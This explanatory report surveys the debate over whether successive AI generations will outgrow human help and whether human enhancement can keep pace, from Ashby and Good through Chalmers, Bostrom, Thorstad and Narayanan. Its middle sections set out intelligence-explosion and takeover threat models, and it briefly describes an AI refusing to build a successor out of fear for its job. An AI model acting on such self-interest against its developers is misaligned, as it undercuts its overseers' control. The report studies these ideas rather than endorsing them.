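# Will Future AI Outgrow Human Help, and Can Human Enhancement Keep Pace?

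## What the question asks and where it comes from

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often replace a model within months, once a new one does better in tests. Many arguments about the dangers of AI extend this pattern into the future, with each generation of systems smarter, faster and less dependent on people than the last, until people can neither follow what the machines do nor stop them. One reply is that people could raise their own intelligence, through genetics, brain implants or closer work with computers, and so keep up with the machines, or at least become clever enough to make them safe.

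An *AI generation* is a newly trained model or system that replaces the previous best one. A human generation takes about 25 years. If a new AI generation arrived every six months, there would be fifty in that time.

### Four claims that can come apart

The debate runs together four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Later AI generations will be smarter than earlier ones.
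2. They will be faster.
3. They will need human cooperation less.
4. People can raise their own intelligence enough to matter.

An AI system could prove theorems no mathematician can follow and still depend on people. It would stop running if the staff of the power station supplying its data centre walked out. Its chips would also wear out, and people mine the ores, run the factories and drive the lorries needed to replace them. Greater intelligence might in time let such a system arrange its own supplies, but that would be a further step involving robots and mines.

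A mind can also be fast without being more intelligent. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that merely runs fast, and "strong superhumanity" for one of higher quality. He thought the weak kind could still be dangerous. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would get through a year of planning in about half a minute of their time, and Vinge expected him to talk his way out. "Faster" can also refer to the rate at which new generations appear, which can vary independently of thinking speed, so a slow-thinking system may still have a better successor next month.

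Machines can also come to need less human help without becoming more intelligent. Automatic lifts, for example, put lift operators out of work without being smarter than them.

A treatment that added 30 points to people's IQ would make the fourth claim true even if AI research had stalled. The same treatment might also work perfectly but come too late, because the children who received it were still at school when AI overtook everyone. The claim also depends on what "enough to matter" means. Keeping level with AI would take more enhancement with each generation of AI, but making AI safe may take less. That task is usually called *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. If alignment is a hard but finite problem, people would have to become clever enough to solve it once, in time, and could then let AI surpass them.

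### Measuring intelligence, and three ways to raise it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and his is the most widely used definition. Even the strongest chess program does not qualify, because it only plays chess.

For people the usual yardstick is the IQ scale. Test-makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the ordinary unit of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, each further SD is much rarer than the one before:

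| IQ | SDs above average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | about 1 in a billion |

The bottom rows are extrapolated. On this curve, about eight people now alive would stand at +6 SD, and no test-maker could find them all and calibrate a test on them. IQ also ranks people against each other and doesn't measure thought in absolute units, the way joules measure energy. "This machine has an IQ of 1,000" therefore has no clear meaning, and a 40-point gain means only that a person has moved up the human ranking by that much. The scale is still useful with these limits in mind. In this report, *strong enhancement* means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, enough to turn an average person into a gifted one, or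 a gifted person into a rare genius.

*Human enhancement* covers any method that raises people's ability to solve hard problems. There are three kinds. Biological methods act on the brain through genes or medicine. Implants connect the brain to a machine through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. Tools, from pencil and paper to AI assistants, improve what a person can do without changing the brain. Some writers say "intelligence amplification" or "augmentation" instead of "enhancement". Early authors used these terms mostly for tools, and sometimes for machines that did the thinking themselves.

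### Ashby's amplifier

Efforts to build intelligent machines and efforts to strengthen human minds developed together, at first in the same book. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers on the theory of machines and brains. Both men also helped organise that summer's Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI as a field. Their collection included a paper by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist.

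In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began with the worry that people had built a civilisation too complicated for them to understand. The natural response, he wrote, is to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. He then showed the distribution of adult IQ, pointing out that few people score above 150 and nobody above 200. (On the normal curve, about one person in 80 billion would score 200 or higher.) He concluded that human intellect, like muscle, has limits.

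He went on to compare his own time with Rome. Roman engineers who needed more force could use their strongest slaves, and may have thought of breeding stronger ones. Ashby considered this a dead end. The breakthrough came when people stopped looking to their own bodies for power and used Watt's steam engine to tap the power in nature. A workman in Ashby's day commanded a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times what his muscles provided. Amplifying his mind by the same ratio would give him an IQ of a million. That number is rhetorical, since the IQ scale has no such units, but Ashby had a serious design in mind.

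He started from the observation that any random process will produce every answer if it runs long enough. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce, in a suitable code, a textbook trigonometric identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. The difficulty is picking the right answer from all the others, so for his purposes intelligence is the power of appropriate selection.

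Ashby argued that a machine can do better than its designer because selection can happen in two stages. This was his reply to the obvious objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and tells his secretary to ring one of them. He has chosen between two possibilities, which is one bit of selection. The secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, so a small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, worked on this principle. It had four boxes of electrical components that disturbed one another. Whenever its four needles strayed from the centre, it tried one setting after another, out of about 300,000 taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles came to rest. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which setting would work.

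The weak point was time, because a problem with a thousand unknowns, each with a hundred possible values, has 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. If the unknowns can be settled one by one, however, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take little more than a day at one trial a second. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems would break up in roughly this way, though he admitted that nobody had studied the matter properly. He concluded that, in principle, such machines are "not bounded by the powers of their designers".

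So the "amplifier" was an early design for artificial intelligence, and its inventor thought little of improving people directly. People would only have to state the goal. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine searches until it finds an arrangement that satisfies all three conditions. Conditions that nobody listed do not restrict the search, so a very unpleasant society might pass, which is a simple case of the alignment problem. The need for people to state the goal well also limits what the comparison with Watt can prove. Steam engines made strong muscles unimportant because running one takes only a hand on the lever. Whether machine intelligence makes strong minds unimportant depends on how much judgement its operator still has to supply.

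### Partners and tools

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, thought that computers would need a great deal of human help for some time. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig. He had also recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, he saw the answer at once. He studied only himself, and said he hoped he was not typical. He thought computers could take over the clerical work, while people would choose the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare cases that no program covered.

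Licklider described the partnership as an interim. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded to the AI enthusiasts that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He had also noticed a less happy arrangement in the large military control systems of his day, where the remaining operators were there to help the machine, mostly by doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. In terms of the four claims, Licklider accepted that the need for human cooperation would fall, but left open when.

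Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused his whole project on the human side. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with his language, methods and equipment, and he attributed the greater intelligence to that system. He doubted that native intelligence was what held people back. His colleagues had joked that he wanted an "intelligence amplifier", borrowing Ashby's term. He rejected the phrase at first but later adopted it, specifying that he was not trying to raise anyone's inborn ability.

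To show how much depends on equipment, Engelbart's group made a tool worse. They tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Writing became slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and the arm soon tired. Engelbart asked what science, commerce and government would have looked like if people had never had a handier pencil. The experiment shows that bad tools limit what a mind can do, but it is much weaker evidence that better tools will keep extending those limits. For that claim, Engelbart relied on argument and on an imagined architect designing a building at a computer screen.

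Engelbart's plan for the research has held up better. He proposed to augment computer programmers first, partly because his own researchers had to write programs. Better tools would make them better at building tools, which he called the "regenerative" feature of the plan. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a similar loop without people. Having people in Engelbart's loop affects its pace, because somebody has to learn each new tool before it can help build the next, and he wrote that the human mind learns by steps and never by large leaps.

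### Vinge and the hope of a safer road

By the time of Vinge's essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the two projects had become competing ways to reach the same goal. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the connection between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect. The last two are forms of human enhancement, and Vinge still listed intelligence amplification as a separate path twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

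He thought amplification was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions were mostly modest and in Engelbart's spirit, such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He was more guarded about implants. He wrote that a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, and that plugging into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but that adding such a channel to those the brain already has would be vastly harder.

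Vinge had hoped to recommend human enhancement as the safe alternative to AI, since it would let people take part in what was coming. After going through his own proposals, he could say only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options. An early reader had warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had made humans prone to rivalry, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one built on ours.

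### Five views

People today hold five main views on this question, some of which are compatible. One is that each AI generation will be smarter and faster than the last, because AI systems will increasingly do the work of improving AI. Sceptics reply that progress will slow, or that AI will remain a technology under human direction. A third group believes that people can keep pace by enhancing themselves. Others give up on keeping pace but think that a fairly small number of enhanced people could make AI safe by solving alignment. The last view is that enhancement would make matters worse, for instance because cleverer people would also build dangerous AI sooner.

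## The case that each AI generation will be smarter and faster than the last

AI systems have improved with each generation so far, and that alone could lead someone to expect further improvement. The strongest form of this view is that once machines are better than people at designing machines, they will produce even better ones, and progress will no longer depend on how clever people are.

### Good's intelligence explosion

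A British statistician put the argument into a few lines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Spelled out, his reasoning has five steps:

1. People will be able to build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses them.
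3. It can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed it, so the best machine it can design is better than itself.
5. That machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

I. J. Good thought that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

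Much of this follows from Good's definition, which counts design among the things the machine does better than anyone. The definition doesn't show that people can build such a machine, and on that question Good mostly guessed. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine,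 teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The comparison with Newton is reasonable, since his brain can't have needed much more material than his neighbours' brains did, but it doesn't show how to build the first machine, with the intelligence of a lizard.

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. That this didn't happen suggests he underestimated how hard the first step would be, but the later steps of his argument don't depend on the date. He also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor, as one does in a science fiction story because it fears for its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by gradually adding new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on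 building an ultraintelligent machine early. But when he tried to estimate the machine's value, he admitted that he wasn't sure whether it would be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

### Chalmers's three premises

Forty-five years later a philosopher of mind rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic could see exactly what to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

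1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion happening within days. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

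Chalmers gave two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

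The second premise holds if people reach human-level AI through what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more faithful copy of a brain isn't more intelligent, although it might run faster or help researchers find another method. Machine learning is a better candidate, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes the premise easier to believe than it was in 2010, when nobody knew which method would lead the field.

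For the third premise Chalmers used Good's reasoning, and it is here that most of the weight falls.

### The proportionality thesis

Even if Good is right that every machine can design something better than itself, his argument doesn't establish how much better, and an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Chalmers filled this gap with his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

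If each AI generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the fifty AI generations that might fit into one human generation would multiply the starting level by 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level, even though every generation is smarter than the last.

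These percentages need a scale, and IQ doesn't provide one. Chalmers conceded that a change of scale, for instance to a logarithmic one, could make the argument fail. He therefore offered a second version that does without general intelligence. Take some measurable capacity *G*, such as skill at programming, and write *G′* for the highest value of *G* in any system that a given system can create. The argument needs two assumptions:

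- People can create a system whose *G* is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1.
- If one system has a higher *G* than another by some ratio, its *G′* is higher by at least the same ratio.

The first machine then has at least δ times its makers' capacity to create *G*. Its makers could produce a system at the machine's own level, so the machine can produce one at δ times that level. After *n* generations, *G* is at least δ<sup>n</sup> times the human value. The second assumption restates the proportionality thesis in a form that someone could in principle test.

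An explosion in programming skill would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities grew with it. Chalmers thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he left open how far it would hold for waging war or making peace. A weak connection between programming skill and another ability could be enough, because a system that lacks the ability might still be able to write another system that has it.

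Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that Turing's capacity for design was only somewhat greater, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a modest advantage in talent can have a large effect. But Turing worked when the computer was nearly ready to be invented, and several other people were close to it. His lead over his contemporaries is also weak evidence on whether each further step gets harder, which is what the thesis is about. The thesis is more likely to hold in the weaker form that Chalmers thought sufficient, where it applies to one type of system over a limited number of generations. Few of the academics who commented on his paper took up the point, and in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on it. Researchers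 have since tried to measure whether the gains shrink by comparing the effort put into AI software with the resulting efficiency.

Chalmers expected any obstacle to come from motives. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. He discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government would stop people from building AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first.

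### Speed, number and quality

Chalmers's comparison with a mouse suggests a mind of a different order. A system could also outdo people by being quick, or by being numerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separates these possibilities into three forms, which a reading group's guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises as follows:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
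- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts.
- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

The first and last correspond roughly to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. Bostrom set a high threshold for the collective form, the least familiar of the three. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, the group's overall performance must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and universities are also made up of many smaller intellects, but they don't meet this threshold.

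The forms are good at different things. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also loses time communicating, and some tasks can't be divided. Bostrom nevertheless thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast enough mind of ordinary quality could spend many subjective years working out how to build a better one.

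### Why digital minds have room to grow

Bostrom also listed the physical advantages of digital minds, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. The hardware figures are:

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of a single element | about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
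| Number of elements | a little under 100 billion neurons | expandable up to very high physical limits |
| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return within 10 milliseconds | about 0.11 cubic metres | about the size of a dwarf planet |

The last row follows from the signal speeds. A ten-millisecond round trip allows five milliseconds each way, and a nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in that time. A brain much wider than that could not work as a single unit on this timescale. Skulls are much smaller, and a bigger brain would also need more energy and cooling. A computer can fill a warehouse and use other machines connected by cable.

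Software also has advantages that no amount of brain tissue would provide. A programmer can change one part of a digital mind, see what happens and undo the change. Copying a digital mind is quick and exact, while a human baby is born helpless, without its parents' knowledge. Copies could also share what they learn by exchanging files. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program, all knowing everything that any of them had learned in the past hour. He added that this requires a common format for memories, which the first brain emulations would lack.

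Exact copies of a trained AI model are interchangeable, so a developer can improve the model once and install the improvement in every copy. Training can also draw on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes AI researchers that spend the equivalent of a million years on a field of mathematics that is only five years old.

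These limits also matter for enhanced people. Chalmers accepted that enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, since smarter people might find further ways to enhance themselves. But he expected the speed of biological processes, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit the explosion as long as the brain kept its biological core. He suspected that such enhancement would be at best a first stage.

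### From clock rates to thinking speeds

How fast a mind thinks depends on both the speed of its parts and the number of steps each thought takes. A processor running at two billion cycles per second is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times per second, but a digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

The brain does a lot in each step because billions of neurons work at the same time. Bostrom calculated that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, yet people can recognise a face in less than a second. In 1965, Good expected computers to reach a millionfold advantage in pulse speed, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to compete with the brain.

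The strongest recent version of the speed claim comes from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares neurons, which fire a hundred times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times. Even if doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a digital mind would think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation is about what physics permits on existing hardware, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand sequential steps, though they concede that scientists have reached no consensus on it. Nobody knows how to build the machine they describe, so their figure is little guide to the AI systems that companies run now.

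Output is a more useful measure for those systems. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, a round number chosen for illustration, produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. If a person reads 240 words a minute and types 40, the model writes about 19 times faster than the person reads and more than 100 times faster than the person types. On a chip that ticks two billion times a second, each token takes 20 million ticks, so most of the ten-millionfold advantage has gone into the calculations behind each word.

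Even these smaller ratios don't measure how quickly the model does research. It may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. The expert also types for only a small part of the day and has many thoughts she never writes down.

### Researcher-years per month

Numbers may matter more than speed. Suppose a large cluster contains 100,000 AI chips, and each chip on average keeps one copy of the model at work on its own task. (Chips usually run in groups that serve many tasks at once, so the true figure could be well above or below one per chip.) That makes 100,000 copies, which happens to be the starting population that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses as an illustration. The copies run day and night for a 30-day month, or 720 hours each, while a human researcher works 2,000 hours a year. If every copy is as able as a human researcher,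 the results are:

| Working speed of each copy | Researcher-years per calendar month |
|---|---|
| Same as a person | 36,000 |
| 10 times a person | 360,000 |
| 100 times a person | 3.6 million |

The world's roughly ten million human researchers put in about 830,000 researcher-years each month. A single cluster in the middle row would do over 40 per cent as much. However, the cluster figures assume that the copies are as able as human researchers. If nine-tenths of the copies' work was useless, each figure would fall by a factor of ten, and if the copies failed at some essential part of research, the total would mean little.

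The number of copies would also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that each year the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold. Together these trends would allow the "AI population" to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. At that rate the cluster in the middle row would overtake all human researchers in a little over three months.

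A month containing 360,000 researcher-years of work would produce less than 360,000 years of progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and the easier discoveries are made first. In the growth model of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort must increase at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time.

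Experiments also take time, however fast the researcher thinks. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results. Thinking ten times faster shortens it by 45 per cent, and even thinking infinitely fast only halves it. If waiting takes up just a tenth of the time, the project can go at most ten times faster. Drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and AI research has to wait for training runs, which also occupy chips that could otherwise run more copies of the AI doing the research.

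The same limit applies to what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. By the eleventh, the designers would have to design, build and start running a new generation of chips in about 17 hours. Chalmers recognised that physics rules out endless doubling, but chip manufacturing would become an obstacle long before physical limits did.

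*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought paper, responds that, with abundant thinking available, researchers could choose experiments very carefully, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. Some fields, such as mathematics and much of computer science, need few physical experiments, so they could advance quickly while particle physics stalled. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, despite these obstacles. Even if that is right on average, a particular technology could take longer.

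### An explosion that starts gradually

Good's argument begins with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. This makes it easy to imagine two separate phases, with steady progress while people do all the AI research and a sudden jump when the machine takes over.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was among the leading models, thought this picture was too all-or-nothing. Language models could not do AI research by themselves, but they could already write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Researchers who handed over these tasks could build the next models somewhat sooner. Those models would take over harder tasks and speed up work on their successors even more. Her evidence was anecdotal. She knew several researchers who said the models made them meaningfully more productive, and one who put off all coding for six hours while ChatGPT was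 down.

By the same arithmetic as for experiments, such a process could begin with small gains. If AI takes over a fifth of the working time in a research project and does its share almost instantly, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. If it takes over half, the project goes twice as fast, and if it takes over nine-tenths, ten times as fast. These figures are upper limits because they assume that people spend no time checking the results. Most of the acceleration comes late, when only a small part of the work still has to be done by people.

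On this account, the feedback can begin before any system meets Good's definition. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before AI could do all of the research and how much after. But she concluded that anyone who had assumed people would do all the work should expect AI to reach milestones earlier and move through them faster.

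## The case that AI progress will slow or stay under human direction

Sceptics have made three arguments, and any one of them could succeed even if the other two failed. The first is that AI systems could take over more and more of the research on their successors and still gain less with each generation. The second is that they might have to wait for things that thinking alone can't supply, such as experimental results or a new chip factory. The third is that a capable system might have its own reasons not to build a successor.

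### Good ideas become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) concedes more than most sceptics do. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, so he does not challenge Chalmers's first premise. His objection is to the claim by Good and Chalmers that rapid growth in intelligence would follow.

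Most models of an intelligence explosion involve *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, rather than the same time as in exponential growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. As a caution, Thorstad points to a well-known model from 1960 in which world population grew hyperbolically and became infinite in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the projection Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

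Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to slow down too is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew about eighteenfold. This objection challenges the proportionality thesis, on which Chalmers's third premise depends. It doesn't affect Good's first four steps, since each machine may still design a better one, but repeating the process, as his fifth step requires, would add less and less. Thorstad doesn't think AIs doing research would escape the problem, because the easy discoveries will already have been made.

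Another of his reasons is that better hardware needs mines, factories and power supplies, and one slow process can hold up all the others. This casts doubt on the words "soon after" in Chalmers's second and third premises. Physical limits could stop progress altogether. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. The repetition Good describes would have to end at some such limit, and if that limit lies below AI++, Chalmers's third premise is false.

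Thorstad also doubts that more computing power produces proportionately more intelligence. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This weakens support for Chalmers's second premise, which requires a method that people can easily extend.

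Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This places the burden of proof on those making the claim, without disputing a particular premise. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person doesn't meet that burden. The comparison covers only one early moment in the history of computing, and it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

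Bostrom had offered a more detailed argument, built on an equation:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Suppose an AI does the research on itself, so that its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, because the rate of growth is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup> and growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom supported the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort had to grow eighteenfold.

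The best reply is that an eighteenfold rise in research effort is small compared with the growth in chip capacity, which doubled every two years and so multiplied about three million times over the same 43 years. Each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the last, and society supplied it by training more engineers. If the engineers had been programs running on the chips, every doubling of capacity could also have doubled their number, and each doubling would then have taken a little over half as long as the one before. Ideas would still have become harder to find, but the number of researchers would have grown faster than the effort required. This calculation ignores duplicated work and the time needed to build chip factories, and we can't tell from the history of chips whether the balance between researchers and difficulty is equally favourable for AI software.

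The same reply partly weakens the point about linear gains, because more chips allow more copies of a system to run, even if they add little to the intelligence of each copy. Whether gains look linear also depends on the units. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so odds rise exponentially when points rise steadily. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. They can now cite the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, though a system that handles tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent.

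Even growth that Thorstad considers too slow for an explosion could leave people far behind. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, but that is still less than one human generation. His argument matters more for how much warning people would get. Slower progress gives rival projects time to catch up and society time to react, which would make it harder for a single system to seize control of the world.

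### The slowest step sets the pace

A laboratory with all the intelligence it wanted could still lack other things it needs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but still count as "normal" in their sense. They reject the common picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how people should treat the technology.

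Narayanan explained the mechanism in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations have to rebuild their work around them. He expects the rebuilding to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which didn't work. They needed forty years to learn to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

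Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, generalises the limit that slow experiments place on research. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, maintaining and answering for the result. For a 30-day project with ten days of coding, the law gives these figures:

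| Speed of coding | Days of coding | Days of other work | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 20 | none |
| 10 times faster | 1 | 20 | 1.43 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 | 20 | 1.49 times |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 20 | 1.5 times |

Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves less than a day. But the cap holds only while the other steps stay slow. If AI also did half of the other work almost instantly, the project would take ten days, a threefold speed-up.

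Some steps look hard to speed up. Narayanan points out that testing a new medical treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of its tasks, so a firm could hand those over completely. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so somebody would have to check everything. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

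AI agents may lack the judgement that AI research requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in August 2026 that the agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. They also finished with more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent.

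Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew they were reading an AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are known for taking one side in this debate, though they recruited some colleagues who don't share their expectations. They call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the test with newer models. The agents of mid-2026 clearly had trouble with open-ended research, but the test can't show how long that will last.

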